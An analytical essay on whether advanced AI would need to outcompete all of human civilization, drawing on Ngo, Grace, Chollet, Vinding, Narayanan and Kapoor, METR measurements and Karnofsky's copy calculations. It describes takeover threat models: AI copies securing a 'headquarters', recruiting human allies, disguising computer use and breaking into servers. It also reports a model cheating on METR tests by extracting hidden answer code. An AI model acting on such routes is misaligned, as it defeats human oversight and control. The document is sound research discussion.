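# Whether advanced AI must outcompete human collective intelligence rather than individual humans

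## The ape comparison and the question it leaves open

The ape comparison is a common argument that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and gorillas, including whether their forests are cut down. According to the argument, humans have this power because they are more intelligent than other apes, and a machine more intelligent than humans would have similar power over us. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls it the second species argument, because humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

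In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the ape comparison, a fairly small edge in general intelligence gave humans language, technology and large societies, and the edge grew as each generation added to what it inherited. Ngo likewise argues that intelligence gives people control by letting them run complex societies and use advanced technology, and that AI systems will eventually do better than people at the tasks that maintain this control. Proponents don't claim that early humans simply outwitted apes in a fight. The argument also requires the AI to have goals that people don't share, but that premise raises questions separate from the dispute here, which is about power.

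The argument skips a step by using "humans" to mean both individual people and humanity as a whole. One human is smarter than one chimpanzee, and humanity is more powerful than all chimpanzees together, but the first fact is about brains and the second is about a population with a long history. Showing that an AI is smarter than any person therefore doesn't establish that it would be more powerful than humanity. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* complains that people treat "as intelligent as a human" and "as intelligent as humanity" as the same without noticing.

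The post itself raises a different objection, that the comparison rests on a single case. Chimpanzees also live alongside leopards and lions. They are presumably smarter than these cats, yet they don't remake the landscape for their own purposes, and the cats kill them fairly often. If greater intelligence reliably brought dominance, one would expect to see other examples in nature. The post disclaims expertise, and this objection doesn't refute the ape argument, because there may be a threshold that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not. But then the argument needs a second threshold, somewhere above us, for AI to cross. The post leaves open whether one exists. The answer depends largely on what the first threshold was, and researchers still dispute how far brains or accumulated culture explain it.

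### What no single person could make

Nobody could make an ordinary pencil alone. A person starting from nothing would have to find and mine graphite, dig clay, build a kiln to bake the two together, fell and saw a cedar, smelt aluminium for the band, and produce rubber for the eraser. They would first have to make the tools for each job, and most people could not make even a saw.

The lone pencil maker lacks *cumulative culture*, the knowledge, skills and institutions that build up over generations until no single person could have invented them. Manufacturers have baked powdered graphite with clay since the 1790s, and no one in a pencil factory today had to discover the method. Working alone, the maker also lacks *collective intelligence*, a group's ability to solve problems using its tools and ways of organizing. Miners, foresters, chemists and shipping clerks together get a pencil into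 a shop for less than a dollar, though hardly any of them could describe the whole process. *Human civilization* here means people together with their institutions, tools, stored knowledge and accumulated resources, so it includes both cumulative culture and collective intelligence, as well as physical resources such as mines and power stations.

Two terms describe the other side. A *superintelligence* is an AI system, or group of systems, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. A *decisive strategic advantage* is Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete control of the world. The definition of superintelligence compares a machine with people taken one at a time, even if they are the best ones. The definition of decisive strategic advantage concerns everybody at once. Someone could accept that superintelligence is coming and still deny that it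 would bring such an advantage, without any contradiction. (An AI could also do terrible damage while falling short of world control, for instance in an attack that destroyed the AI as well.)

### Three bars

People who say that AI will "surpass humans" may mean that it will match one expert, match a large group of people working together for a long time, or overpower a civilization that resists it.

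In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposes a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that makes the difference between one expert and a large group precise. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it does the majority of cognitive tasks better than most experts can when each expert has time *t* per task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals or reviewing scientific papers, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or supervising a large project.

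He then adds the size of the group. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans working together on tasks for time *t*. Matching one expert for a day roughly corresponds to *t* = 1 day and *n* = 1, though the second definition uses "any" where the first uses "most". Matching a research institute of a thousand people over ten years would be (10 years, 1,000). When Ngo thinks about superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that would beat everyone alive working together for a year. That is far more demanding than "smarter than the best human", and anyone who uses "superintelligence" this way has already built much of the comparison with humanity into the definition.

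The scale handles culture slightly awkwardly because it counts only the time spent on the task. A physicist with one hour to answer a question brings decades of training to it, along with several centuries of other people's physics. One commenter on Ngo's post gave the example of the string theorist Edward Witten, whose snap judgments draw on intuitions that took him years to build. So even the lowest ratings compare the AI with a person who already carries a great deal of culture. At the other end of the scale, eight billion people working for a year add only one year's work to a culture that took millennia to build. Ngo thinks a year is nearly enough for any purpose, because people can almost always break longer projects into parts that don't need the full context. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer.

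Hours may also be the wrong unit. The commenter who brought up Witten contrasted summarizing a 10,000-page book with designing a new kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), each of which might take a person a month. The designer spends that month inventing new concepts, which the commenter thought language models would never manage without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo conceded that AI would not master all month-long tasks at the same time, though he expected the gaps in timing to be smaller than one would otherwise think. The disagreement matters for the ape comparison because cumulative culture grows when people invent concepts that others can use.

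Ngo's scale compares results on tasks that each side does separately, so it doesn't measure whether an AI could overpower a civilization. In a conflict the sides act on each other, and people who had lost every such comparison might still control the weapons and the switches to the data centres. The better thinker can also lose. Another commenter on the chimpanzee post gives the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best reply is then to swerve, and making that commitment takes very little intelligence. But an AI might win a conflict without being better than eight billion people at everything, if it were better at the few things that decided the outcome.

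Some researchers do predict that AI will meet this last standard. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. She expects that if AI speeds up its own development in a feedback loop, the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Such systems do not exist yet, and the magazine notes that many premises behind these forecasts remain hotly contested.

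### What the measurements compare

METR also produces the best-known measurements of how AI compares with people on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. Evaluators pay skilled people to do a set of tasks and record how long they take. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the AI works, which is usually much less.

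METR's estimates have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists them as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. By May, METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

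In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. That is one task, scored by one organization, but it is closer to the lidar example than to the book summary.

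A week-long horizon does not make a model a one-week AGI in Ngo's sense, because his definition covers most cognitive tasks, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times also come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows it well. The effect may be large in OpenAI's own research, where *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's agents in October at 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Taken at face value, these figures put the 50% horizon at a few hours at most, perhaps a tenth of a working week. The two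 organizations measure differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

The more important limit for the ape comparison is that *n* is always one. METR's human times come from individual professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR deliberately leaves out work that many people could share, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the benchmark, quotes METR's admission that none of the tasks in its original paper involved interacting with other autonomous agents, and that having to coordinate or compete with them would probably make tasks harder.

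Extending the trend wouldn't show how an AI would do against a company of ten thousand people, let alone a society trying to stop it. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in some 20 months, but that would still be a comparison with one person working for a year.

### How our position differs from the apes'

The people in METR's tests used programming languages that others had invented and skills that others had taught them, and in a sense the models did too. This suggests two differences between the apes' situation and ours.

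An AI that came into conflict with people would face a civilization with libraries, factories and armies. Early humans faced nothing comparable from chimpanzees, which teach one another a few things but have no civilization.

AI can also use the culture humans have built up. Humans gained very little from what chimpanzees knew and had to develop their own knowledge over thousands of generations, but developers train AI models on an enormous body of human writing before the models do any work. One commenter on the chimpanzee post suggests that someone with the computing power and code for a modern language model in 1950 might not have got much out of it, because there was no internet to train it on.

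There are three main responses to the ape comparison. The researcher Katja Grace has argued that AI dominance would be harder to achieve than the comparison suggests, because an AI would have to outdo a whole civilization. A second response is that it would be easier, because an AI can learn from that civilization and work inside it. A third is that sufficiently capable AI would prevail regardless of what gave humans their power over apes.

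## The case that AI would face a harder contest than humans did

A clever person with no society around them gets very little done. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), bases her objection to the ape comparison on this. She compares Alice, a stone-age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of the 21st century. Fetching one pot of water could take Alice a whole day of hard work, but Bob can have drinks, furniture, electronics and information delivered from across the oceans.

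Human intelligence produced much of Bob's power, but hardly any of that intelligence was his own. It belonged to Alice and the generations between them, who passed on what they learned. Bob's contemporaries also coordinate far better than Alice's. For Alice, large-scale cooperation might mean an occasional meeting where several tribes trade, while Bob has banks, instant messages and the internet.

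In the thought experiment, Bob is far more powerful than Alice because he has the better society, even though she has the better brain. Few people would dispute that result. Brains could still have helped separate humans from chimpanzees, since only creatures with human brains have ever built a society like Bob's, and Grace allows that intellect helps. For the wider claim about our species, she points to Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which she says she had not read.

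She also compares people within one society, where today's geniuses live much like everyone else. By the estimates she gives, someone with an IQ of 130 earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and elected politicians are only slightly smarter than the public. This evidence is weaker than the story of Alice and Bob, because a machine might differ from us by much more than 30 IQ points.

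Grace concludes that an AI merely as smart as a human, with nothing else to draw on, would do about as well as Alice, producing "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". To match a modern genius, the AI would also need what the genius gets from society, including accumulated information and *affordances*. Grace thinks the AI could largely get the information by reading the internet. Affordances are the actions a society lets someone take, such as owning property, signing contracts or holding office, and people could decide not to grant these to AI.

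### A share in a common stock

Grace thinks that even if people granted an AI every privilege, being twice as smart as any human would not necessarily give it technology twice as good as ours. A person's work buys a small piece of what the whole society has produced. A smarter person's work buys a larger piece of the same stock, so even the richest person alive, who can buy a million phones, cannot buy one from 2050.

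Suppose *N* people each add an equal amount *c* to a society's technology in a year, for a total of *Nc*. If one of them becomes twice as productive, the total rises to (*N* + 1)*c*, a gain of 1/*N*. With 100,000 people, that is a thousandth of one percent. That person's income might double, but the technology they could buy would barely change.

Grace's main example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people took several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the help of John von Neumann, an extraordinarily gifted mathematician. Grace writes that anyone who expects a single entity somewhat smarter than a person to outdo such an effort is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

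That figure is a headcount, not a measure of how much thinking the bomb required. Most of the workforce built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and far fewer people worked on the physics. A much better physicist might have replaced a large part of the scientific staff. But that physicist would still have needed the plants, so the example supports Grace's conclusion partly for a reason that has little to do with intelligence.

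The assumption that contributions add up also fails for some tasks. In Grace's example, several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, so humanity as a whole can't either, and hiring more people who can solve nines may not help. The first AI to solve a ten would be only slightly better than the best human, yet ahead of everyone put together. In a conflict, the equivalent might be finding a flaw in widely used software that no human expert could find. The factor of a hundred thousand applies to work that people can divide among themselves, but it might be close to one for a problem that depends on the single best solver.

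Grace expects that a moderately superhuman AI would gain power mainly through its wages, if it had any. She compares it to a household, whose members sell their labour and buy medicines and computers rather than trying to develop their own in secret, because society's shared stock of technology is so much larger than anything they could build. The AI's discoveries would mostly go to whoever bought its work. But companies don't need to pay an AI to motivate it, and the proceeds would probably go to its owners. The AI might still gain some influence covertly, for instance by writing advertisements that satisfied the client and slightly furthered its own goals.

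The household comparison works only for small participants. Companies keep trade secrets, and governments develop weapons that they don't sell. In the Manhattan Project, a government had enough people and money to build up a private stock of knowledge in secret. An AI system or group of systems with resources on that scale would have much less reason to trade its discoveries away.

### Civilization as the inventor

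François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, had already made a more ambitious version of the argument in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Grace asks how much power a smart AI would have, while Chollet asks whether such an AI could make itself much smarter. He argues against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until AIs far surpassed people.

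Chollet's reason is that individual brains don't do the inventing. He describes a brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture, and says most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He writes that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that a person of great potential born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Chollet's essay passage by passage.

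Chollet then applies this to AI design, noting that no human has built an AI smarter than a human. If anyone ever does, he argues, it will be because billions of people accumulated knowledge and tools over thousands of years. A superhuman AI would likewise be one contributor among many and, like any person, could not build something greater than itself on its own. It would add to civilization's progress without starting a separate, faster process.

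In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet says that recursive self-improvement is real but usually doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. For example, an AI that designed experiments a hundred times faster might spend nearly all its time waiting for the results.

Bottlenecks are a good reason to expect less than the most dramatic forecasts predict. The claim that no AI could build a greater AI is harder to defend, because it rests on the disputed assumption that an AI would contribute about as much as one person. Yudkowsky objects that even the greatest human scientists had the same kind of brain as everyone else, so we can learn little from their limits about a very different mind. AI companies also compete hard for talented researchers, which they would have little reason to do if, as Chollet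 writes, human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

The economist Robin Hanson defended a related view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that growth comes from many improvements spread across an economy, where firms copy, buy and build on one another's work. He therefore doubted that one AI project could improve itself in isolation until it outgrew the rest of the world. Someone could accept Hanson's view without accepting Chollet's, because it depends on how much AI projects share and trade rather than on what a single mind can do. Hanson's argument would be much weaker if one project learned to do nearly everything itself. Even growth that is spread across an economy can be very fast, and it might not leave people in control.

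The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, cites the software engineer Ramez Naam for the point that engineers already use their latest technology to build the next. Chip designers, for instance, have long relied on computers. This makes self-improving AI less of a break with history than it can seem, and makes it less likely that the feedback loop of machines improving machines will begin at one dramatic moment. It is much weaker evidence about how fast that loop will run once people are no longer doing a large share of the work.

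### A step from zero to one

Grace and Chollet argue that one AI would be small compared with a civilization. Another reason, from Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), is that humans have already taken the step that put them so far ahead of the other apes. Unlike chimpanzees, modern humans have a symbolic language that can represent complex concepts, and they build on their ancestors' inventions. Vinding calls each of these a difference between zero and one, and he argues that nobody can repeat such a step.

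One of his examples is physics, where humanity went from having no theory of how the planets move to predicting their positions very accurately. A superior intelligence could improve the predictions slightly, but it could not repeat the gain from no theory to an accurate one. Another example is energy. A chimpanzee harvests only what it digests, while humanity harvests hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. An AI might harvest more, but humanity's total is growing anyway.

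If Vinding is right, AI could not be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a chimpanzee's. He quotes Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish don't understand people mainly because they seem unable to understand anything abstract. Humans can think abstractly and have sciences of mind, so they can work out a lot about minds more capable than their own.

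Vinding also argues that early humans presumably had about the same capacity for mathematics and science as we do, but no culture that could teach them these things. Most of the human leap in technology and understanding came later, over thousands of years, as knowledge and tools improved each other. He concludes that people who credit this leap to better individual brains will expect far too much from a better "brain" in one machine.

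The timing is a problem for the rest of his argument. If most of the gap opened gradually among people who already had language and cumulative technology, then most of our advantage came after the step from zero to one. AI could gain a further advantage of the same sort over us.

Yudkowsky's comparison of 1517 with 2017 shows how large such an advantage can be. People in 1517 had language, writing, printing presses and guns, so they were well past both of Vinding's steps. Yet an army from 1517 would lose to one from 2017 about as surely as a troop of chimpanzees would. People in 1517 also could not have recognized the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how the temperature of a gas relates to its pressure. MIRI's reply gives this as an example of how one civilization can solve problems by means that another would not recognize as solutions.

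Vinding could answer that someone from 1517, unlike a chimpanzee, could learn the physics of gases. That difference is important if there is time to learn, but it would be little help to the army of 1517, which would need to understand its opponent's weapons before the battle ended.

The comparison is weaker as evidence about AI in particular. Brains hardly changed between 1517 and 2017, so the whole difference came from accumulated culture, and hundreds of millions of people took five centuries to produce it. An AI would have to get a similar lead by advancing much faster than everyone else while keeping its results to itself. If it advanced *k* times as fast as the rest of the world and shared nothing, it would need *L*/(*k* − 1) years to get *L* years ahead:

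| Speed compared with everyone else | Time to get 500 years ahead | Time to get 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 500 years | 30 years |
| 10 times | 56 years | 3.3 years |
| 50 times | 10 years | 7 months |

The last row uses a number from Yudkowsky's reply. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, AI might progress only fifty times faster, since their experiments would still need computing time. He was talking about AI research alone, and most technology also requires factories and physical tests. Grace describes a possible world with little room to improve on human performance. In that world, after a brief golden age, science stays extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck, which rules out medicine. She guesses that there is a lot of room, though she says this isn't obvious. The 30-year column matters more for a conflict than the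 500-year one, because armies have won wars with leads much smaller than five centuries.

Vinding also argues, using chess as a limited example, that there isn't much room to improve on the best humans. Players receive Elo ratings, which predict how often one will beat another. A beginner is rated about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that put perfect play at around 3600. Carlsen's peak is therefore more than 2,500 points above a beginner's rating but only about 700 below perfect play.

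But on Vinding's own figures, a player 700 points behind can expect to score about 1.5 percent, so the best human may be most of the way to perfect play and still lose almost every game. Grace makes a similar point about competitive tasks in general, where success depends on being better than the opponent. That humans are already most of the way to the best possible performance is reassuring for work such as predicting the planets' positions, where a slightly better answer is worth only slightly more, but it is much less reassuring in a fight over who controls something.

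### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent version of the case is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They say the important quantity is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they avoid the word "intelligence" as far as possible. Modern humans differ very little from their distant ancestors in biology, yet they can change the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

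This is close to Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob, but Narayanan and Kapoor use it differently. They divide the route to disaster into two steps. First, AI systems become more capable and so gain power, and then people lose control of them. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people who worry about superintelligence assume too quickly that power will follow, and so concentrate on giving powerful AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from gaining that power. They recommend audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns when a system crosses a safety threshold, and the security principle of least privilege, which limits a system's access to what its task requires.

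They also think there will be time to do this, because technology spreads slowly. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, took a few hours to surpass every human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and feedback, but this took more than two decades because errors on real roads are dangerous. Electricity hardly raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers.

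Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restate the central claim that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If an AI can't open a bank account or enter a laboratory, a better algorithm doesn't directly change that. Narayanan and Kapoor add in parentheses that the limits "should be" external. They describe the original essay as partly a prescription, and this part of the argument depends on people following it by restricting AI systems' access. An AI would face a much easier contest if its owners gave it access because that was convenient or profitable.

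Two predictions from the April 2025 essay would be informative if they failed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that chance limits every forecaster and that good human forecasters are already near the limit. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and warned against relying on experiments in which participants have little to lose, such as a £20 bonus they are persuaded to give to charity. Persuasion matters more for the contest with civilization, because an AI that could talk people into giving it access would get around many of the external limits.

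The guide acknowledges in a footnote that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, although it doesn't expect that to produce superintelligence. The original essay also excludes military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. That may be sensible in an essay about economic and social change, but the evidence about slow adoption therefore comes mostly from hospitals, factories and offices, and we can infer little from it about how an armed conflict would go.

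The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology, because gradual adoption could still lead to a result unlike anything electricity or the internet produced. In particular, an AI system with goals of its own, unlike a dynamo, might look for a way around the rules that apply to it.

The disagreement continued in 2026. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticize writers on AGI who treat it as a substance that will dissolve human institutions and leave only pure progress. This criticism bears on the ape comparison because courts, markets and governments are part of what an AI would have to overcome. A forecast that starts with their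 disappearance therefore assumes the result of the contest.

### From one system to many

Nearly all of Grace's examples concern one entity, or a few, slightly above human level. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is well short of superintelligence. Her case against a sudden takeover by one such system is strong, because the system would be a new Bob with a somewhat better brain, and it would depend on a society whose members could refuse to deal with it.

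Her best guess is that AI systems would easily beat humans at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with one another. If those are the real sources of human power, AI may be in an even better position than the ape comparison suggests. She also concedes that her doubts about a small number of systems don't rule out great progress by a set of systems that together are more capable than a large number of people.

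The Manhattan Project shows how much the number of systems matters. If we count the project as a hundred thousand people working for three years, it took 300,000 person-years. Ignoring the need for plants and materials, one AI that worked as fast as ten people would take 30,000 years to do the same work, and a hundred thousand copies of it would take under four months. Copies may not divide work that neatly, but Grace's factor of a hundred thousand comes from comparing one worker with many, and it disappears when there are as many AI workers as human ones. Alice's problem was that she had no large society to share discoveries with, and a large population of AI systems could be such a society.

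Grace therefore says that the outcome probably depends on the AI systems' total cognitive labour. They probably can't take over the world if all of them together are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but they probably can if they match a million 21st-century civilizations. It also matters how much of that labour they direct at gaining power, since most of it might go to tasks people assigned.

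If this consideration is important, she imagines that AI at first does a tiny fraction of the world's cognitive labour and takes several decades to do most of it. By then, people have had long experience of dealing with AI attempts to grab power. If the same growth took only a few years, the early systems would still be too weak to take over, but people would have much less time to learn from them.

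## The case that human culture makes AI dominance easier

The story of Alice and Bob can also support the opposite conclusion. If Bob is powerful because he inherited a lot of knowledge and works with many other people, then something that inherits more and cooperates more easily should be more powerful still. An AI system starts from the written record that humanity took millennia to produce. Its developers can copy what one system learns to all the others, and many copies can work together, so human civilization would face a collective of AIs rather than a single one.

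People who make this argument accept most of what Grace and Chollet say about where human power came from. They deny only that humans have special access to that source.

### Inheritance and copying

People pass on culture slowly. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), Henrich, a Harvard evolutionary biologist, gives the example of hunting. Men in hunter-gatherer societies run fastest and see best in their early twenties, but the best hunters are 36 to 40 years old, because hunters have to know hundreds of animals and how to read their tracks. At 18 the men can't yet feed themselves, and their children later have to learn it all again.

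If a hundred people each spend twenty years learning a trade, their society spends 2,000 years of learning time on it. A developer can train one AI model, and ninety-nine copies of it will have the same skills from the moment they start running.

Reading is a weaker advantage than copying. Human civilization already has everything in its libraries, so an AI that absorbed all of it would only catch up. To get ahead, it would have to use this record better than people do, and it might, since no person can read more than a small fraction of it. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Henrich, imagines AIs with a PhD in every field. Henrich compares academic disciplines to tribes and thinks keeping them apart hurts science. An AI that knew every discipline could combine their ideas without having to bring specialists together. How much human know-how the record contains is a separate question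 that researchers can test.

Copying a model also passes on only what it knew at the time. Language models mostly keep the same internal settings while they work, so what one copy learns reaches the others through shared notes or further training. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a small example of sharing through notes. Nine Claude agents (AI models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) worked in parallel, posted their findings to a common forum and recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two humans recovered 23% in a week. Shared notes can evidently work, at least where a numerical score makes it easy to see which findings are worth copying.

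### Ngo's account of superintelligence

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) used copying to explain how human-level AI could become superintelligent. He listed copying, cultural learning and recursive improvement as factors that added little to AI progress at the time but would add a lot once human-level systems existed.

Duplicating a narrow system lets its owner apply it to more tasks, but not to harder ones. A generally intelligent system could split a hard problem into parts and give each part to a copy, so the group could do things the original couldn't. Each copy should also cost far less to run than the original cost to train. Ngo therefore expects that superintelligence will, by default, be a large group of systems.

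Ngo doubts that poor coordination would hold back a group of AGIs, because coordination depends on skills such as language and understanding other minds, and he expects AGIs to surpass people at these too. He also expects them to learn from one another and pass on their discoveries, as people did during the rise of civilization, and he sees little reason to think that humans are near the limit of this ability.

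The recursive improvement Ngo expects is AIs designing and training new models, much as human researchers do now. He doesn't mean a machine rewriting its own code, since editing a neural network directly would be like making someone smarter by brain surgery. This is a fairly direct answer to Chollet, because in Ngo's account a population of AIs builds the new models, not a single mind.

But if Ngo had to choose AI's largest advantages, he would pick data, computing power and algorithms. He stressed the others because people had discussed them less. In the comments on an earlier post, *AGIs as collectives* (2020), he responds to an argument by Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, that AGI will greatly increase economies of scale. Ngo doubts that easier coordination would matter much, because he expects AI systems to differ in intelligence by far more than people do. He adds that nobody would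 want to give one AI all their resources without knowing that it shared their goals. If Ngo is right about intelligence, a collective of AIs would beat humanity mainly because its members were smarter, which is closer to the original ape comparison than to the argument from culture.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, isn't convinced there is a sharp line between one AI and many. He imagines cutting every cable between two sets of computers. If both sets keep pursuing goals, one could say there was more than one AI. Whether they count as one AI or two doesn't change the amount of work the computers do, and Grace concluded that the total amount of work probably decides the outcome.

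### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, that AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them was smarter than a person. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will own enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

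He assumes that this system arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He also assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If *C* is the computing power used in training and *r* is the cost of running one copy for a second, the same amount of computing buys *C*/*r* seconds of work:

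10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.

The developer could thus run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky says that several hundred million copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, which might bring their number into the billions. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky describes a scenario in which tens or hundreds of billions of machine minds do most of the world's thinking.

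The result depends heavily on the inputs, which Karnofsky adapted from a report by Cotra. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate. With her estimate and the same training run, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky says that using central estimates throughout would strengthen his point but put the AI's arrival later. The first population will be smaller if human-level AI arrives sooner and takes less computing power to train. If the training run were a hundred times smaller, for example, the first developer could run only 3 million copies, even with Karnofsky's lower figure for running each one.

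Numbers alone wouldn't protect the copies from someone switching off their servers. Karnofsky thinks they would need at least one "headquarters", meaning property where they could run safely. They might recruit human allies to rent servers and buy land, or make a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work. From a headquarters, the AIs could earn money, build weapons and recruit more people until governments hesitated to attack it. Nearly every step uses something human civilization already provides, such as property law, banks, cloud computing and people willing to make a deal. Grace thought people could decide not to give AI access to these things, but an AI with human allies could use its allies' access.

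Karnofsky also argues that if few human-level AIs existed, the world's unused computing power would itself be dangerous. One escaped system could break into servers, or get people to rent them for it, and use them to run more and more copies of itself.

He asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilization over the internet, which most readers would find alarming. But we couldn't turn off the power on another planet, whereas the AIs' servers would start out in buildings that people own, guard and supply with electricity. The comparison assumes the AIs already have the security that they would need to achieve through the headquarters plan.

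Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, "for some weird reason", and asks what would happen next. He says in a footnote that they might coordinate by emailing each other. His calculation therefore shows how large an AI population could be, but not whether it would act as one side in a conflict.

### How many copies could run today

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), the research organization Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its hardware. It put the company's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). People think at around 380 words a minute, which Epoch AI converts to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing OpenAI's daily output by that number gives about 80 million workers.

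That estimate treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also used GPT-5's token use on METR's software tasks, and found that it took 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a person's working day. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

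Karnofsky's own method gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day of running models. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that would keep about 1.2 million copies running around the clock, or 3.5 million if one counts eight-hour days. (Epoch AI does a version of this with a human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gets about 100,000 workers, and calls that 500 times smaller than its own estimate. Its numbers actually give a factor of about 70.)

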